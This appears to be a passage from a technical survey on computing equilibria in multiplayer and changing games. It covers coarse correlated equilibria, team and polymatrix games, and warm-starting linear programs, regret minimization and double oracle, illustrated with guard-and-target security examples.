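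The strategy combinations played during learning, weighted by how often each occurred, form a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the most a player can gain by switching to a single fixed strategy is that player's average regret. When every player's average regret is close to zero, the distribution is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In the bit game, all three players always picking 1 is such an equilibrium. No player has any regret, because neither opponent could have lowered Player 1's score by changing strategy alone. But the opponents' strategies are the worst possible, since they let Player 1 score 1 instead of 3/4.

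A better history can still be misleading if a program stores only each opponent's average strategy. Suppose both opponents picked 0 in half of all rounds and both picked 1 in the other half, while Player 1 picked each bit equally often in both halves. This is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Player 1 scored 1/2 on average. The program would record that each opponent picks 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the opponents then pick independently with those probabilities, Player 1 scores 3/4 on average. This discrepancy cannot arise in a two-player game, because the payoff of a fixed strategy depends only on the one opponent's average strategy.

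Correlation of this kind can build up even though the players draw independently in every round, because they all react to the same past play. Multiplicative weights does not settle at the minmax strategies of the bit game either. Suppose all players use the same small step size, both opponents pick 1 with probability 1/2 + d, and Player 1 picks 1 with probability 1/2 + e. For small d and e, the changes in d and e are proportional to d − e and 2d, with the same constant. The pair (d, e) therefore spirals outward, and the deviation grows about elevenfold with each full turn of the spiral. The players stay at 1/2 if they start exactly there, but almost any small deviation grows.

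The same problem occurs between larger teams. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note that several natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games, and they see their hardness result as an explanation. An efficient learning rule that always reached a Nash equilibrium in these games could be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

Borgs and colleagues also conclude that, unless PPAD has efficient randomized algorithms, no efficient learning rule for general repeated games with three or more players can always be a best response when everyone else uses it. A player may profit from abandoning the rule, but finding out how may take too much computation.

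Coarse correlated equilibria are useful when the players' joint behavior is what matters, and they are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. For example, the sampling methods of Beaglehole and colleagues find approximate coarse correlated equilibria in multiplayer Blotto, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

### Opponents who can coordinate

Several kinds of multiplayer games remain tractable. In the simplest, a team plays against one adversary and can agree before play on a common source of randomness, such as a list of random numbers, that the adversary cannot see. The team then acts as a single player whose pure strategies are combinations of its members' choices, so the linear program for two players applies. If each of the n − 1 members has m strategies, the payoff matrix has m^(n−1) columns, which is 100 for two members with ten strategies each and 100,000 for five. This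 growth is the only remaining difficulty. If the adversary has ten strategies, some optimal team strategy uses at most ten combinations.

Even if teammates can agree on a strategy beforehand, the problem remains hard when the game has several moves and they learn different things during play. Bridge partners, for example, can agree on a system before the deal but cannot show each other their cards. Together they resemble one player without perfect recall, so the sequence form does not apply and finding the best strategy is NP-hard.

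*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) models a team as an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all members of the team know. Suppose one teammate sees a coin toss and then picks one of two moves, and the other teammate sees only the move. The coordinator cannot see the coin, but can tell the first teammate which move to make for heads and which for tails. There are four such instructions, because either move can be assigned to each side of the coin. After the move, the coordinator works out which results of the toss are still possible and bases the next instruction on them.

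Each state of the coordinator's problem is a set of positions that the team considers possible. The coordinator never forgets anything, so the states and instructions form a game that standard methods can solve. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same set of positions, and merging these duplicate states turns the game tree into a smaller graph. The graph version of counterfactual regret minimization, mentioned in an earlier section, can then run on it.

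The size of this graph depends on how much information the teammates do not share with each other. Carminati and colleagues measure this by a number k and bound the size by a constant times H × (b + 1)^(k+1), where H is the number of positions in the original game and b is the largest number of moves at any point. With two moves per decision, (b + 1)^(k+1) is 81 for k = 3 and 177,147 for k = 10. The method therefore suits games where teammates have few private facts. In their experiments, it found equilibria much faster than earlier methods when k was low.

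Games between two teams with private information are harder still, and the difficulty depends on whether teammates can share random numbers. If they can, computing the value is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could instantly tell whether any logical formula can be satisfied. If teammates must randomize independently, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems for which such a computer could check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Complexity theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ to be strictly larger than Δ₂ᵖ.

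### Games made of pairwise interactions

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbor in a network, must use the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. With ten players and ten strategies each, there are at most 45 two-player games, which take at most 9,000 numbers to write down, while the full payoff table has 10 billion entries.

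Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, proved that linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs of all players always add up to zero. The reason is that a player's payoff from a pure strategy s is a sum over neighbors, with no products of different opponents' probabilities. Write y for all the players' mixed strategies and u_i(s, y) for what player i earns from s against the others. The program is:

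minimize Σ w_i subject to w_i ≥ u_i(s, y) for every player i and every pure strategy s of that player, where each player's probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Each w_i is at least what player i could earn with a best response, which is at least what player i earns under y. Since these payoffs under y add up to zero, the sum of the w_i cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when every player plays a best response, so the optimal solutions are the Nash equilibria. With ten players and ten strategies each, the program has 110 variables.

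The zero-sum condition applies to the whole network and need not hold for each pair. Suppose several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector checks one of the exits in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader they catch, and each evader who gets away wins 1. The payoffs between an evader and an inspector sum to 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's area, and to 0 otherwise. But the total over all players always equals the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

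Games between two teams with pairwise payoffs do not satisfy this condition, even though one team's gain is the other's loss. An interaction between teammates raises both their payoffs or lowers both, so the payoffs from the pairwise games do not cancel. The CLS- and PPAD-hardness results for teams also hold for these games.

Even in a zero-sum polymatrix game, a player can get different payoffs in different equilibria and so have no single value, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. Cai and colleagues give an example in which player a always shows heads, while b and c each show heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their sides match and loses 1 to b otherwise, and b wins 1 from c if their sides match and loses 1 to c otherwise. If c shows heads, b breaks even with either side. In one equilibrium, b then shows tails, and a, b and c get −1, 0 and 1. In another, b tosses a fair coin, and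 all three get 0.

Player c can guarantee 0 by tossing a fair coin, but no equilibrium includes that strategy. Player b would respond by always showing tails to win from a, and c would then do better by always showing heads. Strategies from different equilibria may also not form an equilibrium when combined, so players who compute separately need to agree on which equilibrium to use.

In these games, if the players' joint behavior is a coarse correlated equilibrium, their separate average strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because a player's payoff from a fixed strategy depends only on each neighbor's average strategy. If all players use no-regret rules, their average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, and each player needs to see only the payoffs from their own interactions.

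## Recomputing when the game changes

The methods so far solve one fixed game. When a target gains value, a guard falls ill or a new building opens, an analyst has to decide how much of the earlier work is still valid. Suppose C's value rises from 3 to 4 in the three-target game. The indifference equations now give a game value of 3, guard probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and attack probabilities of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

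Under the old strategy, the defender guards C one time in nine, so an attack on C now earns 4 × 8/9 = 32/9. The defender's best response to the old attack strategy is to guard C, which holds the loss to 8/3. The old pair therefore has an exploitability of 32/9 − 8/3 = 8/9. Uniform play has an exploitability of 4/3, so the old solution is the better starting point. In the first section, where C rose to 5, uniform play was better. The two are equally good when C is worth about 4.36.

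### How much an old solution can lose

If no entry of the payoff matrix changes by more than δ and both players keep their strategies, exploitability rises by at most 2δ. The expected payoff of each attack against the defender's strategy is an average of the entries in one row, so it changes by at most δ, and so does the largest of these payoffs. Similarly, the smallest expected loss the defender can reach against the attacker's strategy changes by at most δ. Exploitability is the difference between that largest payoff and that smallest loss. *CAP-DO* uses this bound for sequences of related games.

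In the example, δ is 1 and the bound is 2, well above the actual value of 8/9. No smaller bound holds in general. If both players always use their first strategy in a 2 × 2 game whose payoffs are all zero, the exploitability is 0. Changing the row player's payoff to δ in the second row and first column, and to −δ in the first row and second column, raises the exploitability to exactly 2δ.

If an analyst accepts an exploitability of 0.05 and the stored solution has 0.01, the solution doesn't need recomputing until some payoff has changed by more than 0.02. Changes are measured from the last game solved, so ten small changes in the same direction can together exceed this limit even if each is harmless. Computing a best response for each player gives the actual exploitability, which is often much lower than the worst case that the limit assumes.

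### New and lost strategies

The bound assumes that both players keep the same pure strategies. Adding a 41st target raises the number of ways to place 10 guards by 32%, from 847,660,528 to 1,121,099,408. The 273,438,880 new plans are exactly those that cover the new target.

A new target worth no more than the value of the game leaves the old equilibrium intact, as a low-value target C did in the first section. If the target is worth more, the attacker can gain by attacking it, because the old defense leaves it uncovered. The original three-target game has value 8/3, so adding a target worth 2 changes nothing, while adding one worth 5 gives the old strategies an exploitability of 5 − 8/3 = 7/3.

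When one of 10 guards falls ill, all the old plans become illegal, but the defender can repair them by drawing a plan as before and dropping one of its targets at random. Every target then keeps nine tenths of its old probability of being guarded, so the attacker's best payoff rises by at most a tenth of the most valuable target's worth. The old attack strategy still guarantees at least as much as before, so the exploitability of the repaired defense and the old attack together has the same limit.

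### What a linear program can reuse

Support enumeration can test the old equilibrium's supports first. If they still give an equilibrium, as they do when C rises from 3 to 4, solving one pair of linear systems is enough to find it.

The simplex method can keep its basis, the list of variables that may be nonzero at the final corner. In the rescaled program from the linear programming section, the basis consists of the weights q_A, q_B and q_C. With C worth 4, the constraints become 6(q_B + q_C) = 1, 4(q_A + q_C) = 1 and 4(q_A + q_B) = 1, which give weights of 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12. These weights and the attacker's probabilities are all positive, so the corner is optimal and the solver needs no pivots.

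If C falls to 1 instead, the same basis gives weights of 13/24, 11/24 and −7/24. The negative weight breaks a constraint, but the attacker's multipliers are all still positive. The dual simplex method can start from such a corner and removes one negative variable per pivot. Here it removes q_C from the basis, leaves slack in the constraint for an attack on C, and reaches weights of 1/4 and 1/6, which scale to guard probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This takes one pivot, compared with two from the usual starting point.

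The kind of change determines which version of the simplex method can continue from the old solution. A new guard plan adds a column, and the old corner still satisfies every constraint, so the ordinary method can continue from there. A new attack adds a constraint that the old corner may violate, which suits the dual method. If many payoffs change at once, the old corner may violate both the constraints and the optimality conditions, and the solver must restore one before it can work on the other.

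A saved basis reduces the number of pivots but not the size of the matrix. In the game with 10 guards and 40 targets, updating the 40 variables in the basis takes very little arithmetic, but proving that the corner is still optimal requires checking all 847,660,528 plans, which have 34 billion matrix entries in total.

An old solution helps interior-point methods less. An optimal strategy usually lies on the edge of the feasible region, where some probabilities are zero, and the method can take only tiny steps from there. Solvers therefore usually start from scratch, which takes a few dozen iterations. First-order solvers such as PDLP can start from any point, including the old strategies.

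For games with a compact linear program, reusing earlier computation hardly matters. A 41st target adds only one variable to the program for 10 guards, and solving a small Blotto program from scratch takes seconds.

### Learning carries the old game along

Learning methods respond to whatever payoffs arrive, but their guarantees apply to averages over all rounds, including those from the old game. They may therefore still need recomputation when the game changes.

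Suppose the players have learned for 10,000 rounds and their average strategies equal the old equilibrium when C rises from 3 to 4. Even if both play the new equilibrium from the next round on, the old strategies still make up a fraction f = 10,000/(10,000 + s) of the averages after s more rounds. The exploitability of the averages is then 8f/9, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 879,000 more rounds.

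Wang and colleagues found the same effect in double oracle with learning. For payoffs between −1 and 1, one of their bounds on the exploitability after T rounds contains the term 4τ/T, where τ is the number of rounds before the last new strategy joins. With τ = 10,000, that term alone stays above 0.01 until round 4,000,000.

The players' current strategies can lag as well. Suppose C is worth 1 for 10,000 rounds of fictitious play. Over those rounds, always attacking A or always attacking B would have earned about 24,000, and always attacking C would have earned 10,000. If C's value then rises to 4, attacking C would earn 4 per round and attacking A or B 2.4, so C needs 8,750 rounds to close the gap of 14,000. Until then the attacker never attacks C, even though it is unguarded. The attacker's regret stays low throughout, because A and B are still the best fixed attacks in hindsight.

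The program can instead recompute the totals with the new payoffs from the opponent's average strategy, as virtual double oracle does for new strategies. This takes one matrix-vector product per player. The total for C jumps to 40,000 and the attacker switches at once. But guarding A or B would have saved the defender 24,000 each and guarding C nothing, so the defender leaves C unguarded for another 6,000 rounds. If the program also divides all the totals by 100, this delay shrinks to 60 rounds.

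The simplest remedy for the averages is to restart them, which discards the old strategies and takes no extra computation. The program must know when the game changed, but a jump in exploitability can reveal this. Another remedy is discounting, which multiplies a round's weight by a factor ρ with every later round. With ρ = 0.999, the averages in the example reach an exploitability of 0.01 after about 4,500 rounds instead of 879,000. However, the average then covers only about the last 1,000 rounds, and over that many rounds multiplicative weights guarantees only that exploitability is at most 0.047 with three strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1. Without discounting, that guarantee would keep improving in a game that never changes. The discount in virtual double oracle is different because it weakens recent rounds as much as old ones.

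### Guarantees for games that keep moving

If payoffs can change arbitrarily in every round, no method can stay near the equilibrium. Useful guarantees therefore depend on how much the game moves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, use three measures over T rounds:

- P adds up the distances between the equilibria of successive games, choosing the equilibria that move least.
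- V adds up the squares of the largest payoff change from each round to the next.
- W adds up the largest payoff difference between each game and the average game.

In one of their examples, the players face matching pennies for the first half of T rounds. In the second half, one column always wins 1 for the column player. The value to the column player is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, but averaging the two matrices gives a game of value 0. If both players follow the current game's equilibrium in every round, the column player's expected total payoff differs from T times the average game's value by T/2, so the equilibrium of the average game is the wrong target.

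The game in this example changes once. P is 1 and V is 4, however long the players continue, while W is T. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does not need any of these numbers as input. It runs several copies of a learning rule with different step sizes, adds one dummy learner for each pure strategy, and learns how to mix them. For 10,000 rounds it runs seven copies, so each player stores and updates about seven times as many numbers as with one copy, but still computes only one matrix-vector product per round.

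Each player's regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, however the game changes and the opponent plays. If both players use the algorithm, the bound falls to about √(1 + V + min(P, W)), which stays constant in the two-phase example. The total exploitability of their strategies over all rounds is then at most proportional to √T, so the average per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T. This result is about the strategies used in each round, so old rounds do not affect it. It remains open whether the bounds are the best possible for changing games.

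A weakness of P is that equilibria can jump when payoffs barely change. If C is worth 2.39 in the three-target game, the attacker hits A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and never hits C. If C is worth 2.41, the attacker hits it half the time. If C's worth alternated between these two numbers every round, P would grow by about 1 per round. Yet one fixed pair of strategies, with attack probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0) and guard probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), has an exploitability of at most 0.01 in both games.

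Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, therefore measure the movement of approximate equilibria and add a charge for their errors. They study optimistic gradient descent, which takes a step toward the better strategies and treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. In each round, take the larger of the two players' possible gains from a best response. The squares of these gains add up to at most a constant times

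1 + (movement of approximate equilibria) + (squared changes in payoffs).

If the two movement terms stay bounded, the average gain falls like 1/√T. The step size depends only on the largest size of the payoff matrices, and the program needs no signal when a new game begins. Anagnostides and colleagues mention that this kind of result could be used to solve variants of one model to see how sensitive the answer is, and to solve poker with different stack sizes.

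Stronger results hold when payoffs are curved, so that each player has a unique best choice and loses more the farther they move from it. If each such game also repeats for enough rounds, the results can depend on squared distances between equilibria instead of the distances themselves. A hundred moves of 0.01 then add up to 0.01 instead of 1.

*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how weighting all past rounds equally can fail even in a curved game. One player chooses a number x, and the equilibrium choice is x = 1 for the first half of the rounds and x = −1 for the second. A rule that always plays the equilibrium of all past payoffs combined moves slowly after the switch and has only reached 0 by the end. Its regret still grows only like log T, where T is the number of rounds.

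Their alternative, forgetting-factor regret, multiplies each past round's error by ρ once for every round since. The current round has weight 1, so the current error tends to zero if this regret does. They prove that the regret tends to zero for a simple gradient method if the distance the equilibrium moves each round tends to zero. Each round, the squared distance to the current equilibrium is at most β times its previous value, where β is below 1, plus an amount that depends on how far the equilibrium has just moved. In their simulation, the game switches halfway through 100 rounds. Their formula gives β = 0.01, so the distance to the new equilibrium shrinks at least tenfold per round. If the equilibrium keeps moving by the same amount, the bound levels off above zero.

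Ordinary matrix games do not meet the conditions of this theorem. Their payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so they have no curvature, and their equilibria often lie on the boundary of the strategy space, with some probabilities at zero. A small penalty can add curvature, but it shifts the equilibrium, so the program gives up some accuracy for faster tracking.

### Warm starts for counterfactual regret minimization

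Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the learning method for game trees, stores regrets at each decision point. *Regret Transfer and Parameter Optimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2014) shows how to carry those regrets over to a game with the same tree but different payoffs.

The program first needs the regrets that the old sequence of strategies would have produced under the new payoffs. Replaying every iteration to get them would take as long as starting again. But if each payoff has the form αθ + β, where θ is a quantity such as the size of a bet, the regrets have the same form. The program can then store the two coefficients for each action and immediately compute the regret for any θ. This doubles the memory for regrets, but only at decision points whose payoffs depend on θ.

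The program then multiplies the old regrets and the old part of the average strategy by a weight w. Suppose a player has a actions and payoffs with a range of Δ, the old run had T iterations, and no action's average regret rises by more than δ because of the change. The regret bound is then the same as if the program had already run wT iterations of the new game, provided that

w ≤ 1 / (1 + 2δ√(aT)/Δ + δ²T/Δ²).

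With three actions, a payoff range of 1 and a million old iterations, δ = 0.001 allows a weight of 0.18 and a head start of 183,000 iterations. With δ = 0.01, the head start is only 7,400. The formula also caps wT at (Δ/δ)², however long the old run was. If the change shifts a regret by 1% of the payoff range, the guaranteed head start is therefore at most 10,000 iterations.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on Leduc poker. They ran a million iterations, raised the bets from 2 and 4 to 2.1 and 4.1, and continued with w = 0.125. Reusing the earlier run saved about 125,000 iterations. Keeping the old regrets unscaled helped at first, but in the long run it did worse than starting from scratch. They used a smaller weight than the formula allows because regret matching usually converges faster than its bound, so new iterations are more valuable than the bound implies.

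 *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) drops the requirement that the program can recompute old regrets exactly and reads approximate values from trained neural networks instead.

A program may also have good strategies, for example from an expert or a simplified version of the game, but no regrets. Setting only the starting strategy does not work. *Strategy-Based Warm Starting for Regret Minimization in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) gives an example in which the row player earns 1 if both players choose their first option, 2 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the first option with probability 2/3. If both start with probability 0.67 instead, the first option looks better for the row player by about 0.01, and the second looks better for the opponent. Regret matching then puts all the probability on these two choices, so the row player earns 0 when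 the second option would have earned 2.

The remedy is to set the regrets as if the program had already run T iterations and the given strategies were their average. With T = 100 in this example, both rows can start with a regret of about 20. One more iteration changes a regret by at most 2, so the strategy shifts gradually, and the given strategy counts as 100 iterations in the average. In a game tree, computing these starting regrets takes a single pass.

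To choose T, Brown and Sandholm run ten ordinary iterations from scratch, fit a curve to the error, and estimate how many iterations it would take to match the quality of the given strategies. If those strategies are the average of an earlier run, T can equal the full number of iterations in that run. Skipping early iterations saves a disproportionate amount of time, because later ones can often ignore large parts of the tree.

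*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses a simpler version, which computes an exact best response to the given strategies and multiplies the resulting regrets by 15 to imitate 15 iterations. In double oracle, each new restricted game contains the previous one. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), which solves these games with CFR, therefore carries over the regrets of the old actions and the running total for the average strategy.

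### Starting double oracle from past games

Double oracle can keep its stored strategies when payoffs change, but it must recompute their payoffs against each other. With 140 strategies per player, this means recomputing 19,600 entries, which takes little time unless each entry requires many simulated games. In the three-target game with C worth 1, the method stores only A and B for each player. When C's value rises to 4, it adds two strategies, an attack on C and a guard at C, while starting over from one strategy per player requires adding four.

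*CAP-DO*, from July 2026, learns from many solved games which strategies to store at the start of a new one. In its test games, a defender inspects 3 of 16, 30 or 40 targets and an attacker hits 3, which gives each player 560, 4,060 or 9,880 pure strategies. Some pairs of attacks do extra damage together and some pairs of inspections cost extra, so payoffs are not sums over individual targets.

For the two larger sizes, the program first solves 100 training games with double oracle. It labels a strategy as useful if double oracle added it as a best response or used it in the final solution. Two models, one per player, learn to predict these labels from features such as the total worth of the targets in a strategy. For a new game, the program scores every strategy, stores the 50 highest-scoring for each player and runs ordinary double oracle. It accepts a solution only if the exploitability,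 divided by a payoff scale, is at most 0.05, so a bad prediction can slow the program down but cannot make it accept a bad solution.

Each check takes two best-response calls, one per player. A run makes 2 to 8 calls with at most three rounds of additions, and 2 to 22 with at most ten. On games with 30 targets and a limit of three rounds, double oracle from a cold start solved 0.7% of the 150 test games and averaged 8 calls. The table compares the trained models with simpler ways to choose the first 50 strategies.

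| Starting strategies | Solved, 30 targets, three rounds | Average calls, 40 targets, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most often useful in training games | 48.7% | 14.0 |
| Taken from the most similar training game | 50.0% | 13.9 |
| Chosen by a hand-written rule | 74.0% | 9.3 |
| Chosen by the trained models | 88.0% | 4.4 |

On 40 targets with three rounds, the trained models solved 90.7% of the games and the hand-written rule solved 52.7%. With ten rounds, the trained models solved every game at both sizes, and the other starting points partly caught up because double oracle had more time to improve them. In a paired test on 30 targets, a version trained without the features of the current game needed about four more rounds of additions on average.

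Tests on 16 targets show why the final check is necessary. When the program used the solution of the first restricted game without checking it, scaled exploitability at the 95th percentile was 0.526 for the simpler of two kinds of model. With the full check, it was 0.042. A larger starting set reduces later work. With 10 strategies per player, the program needed 1.9 rounds of additions on average and 0.104 seconds, and with 50 it needed 0.16 rounds and 0.024 seconds. With 100 it needed almost no additions but took slightly longer than with 50, at 0.028 seconds.

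For 40 targets, the preparation took 294 to 299 seconds per seed (one repetition with its own training games). Solving the training games took 286 seconds of this, or about 2.9 seconds per game, and training the models took 9 to 13 seconds. If a later game also takes 2.9 seconds to solve from scratch, the preparation saves time overall only after more than 100 further games. If the analyst had to solve the training games anyway, it does so after about five.

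The test games are synthetic, independent draws from the same random process as the training games. Real changes may look different from anything in the training data. The experiments also leave out the simpler method of starting from the strategies stored for the previous day's game, which would have an advantage if the game drifted slowly.

The set of pure strategies also stays fixed, so the experiments do not cover adding a 41st target or losing a guard. The program has to score every strategy, which takes about 0.12 seconds when each player has 9,880. At that speed, scoring the 847,660,528 plans for 10 guards would take almost an hour and a half for each new game.
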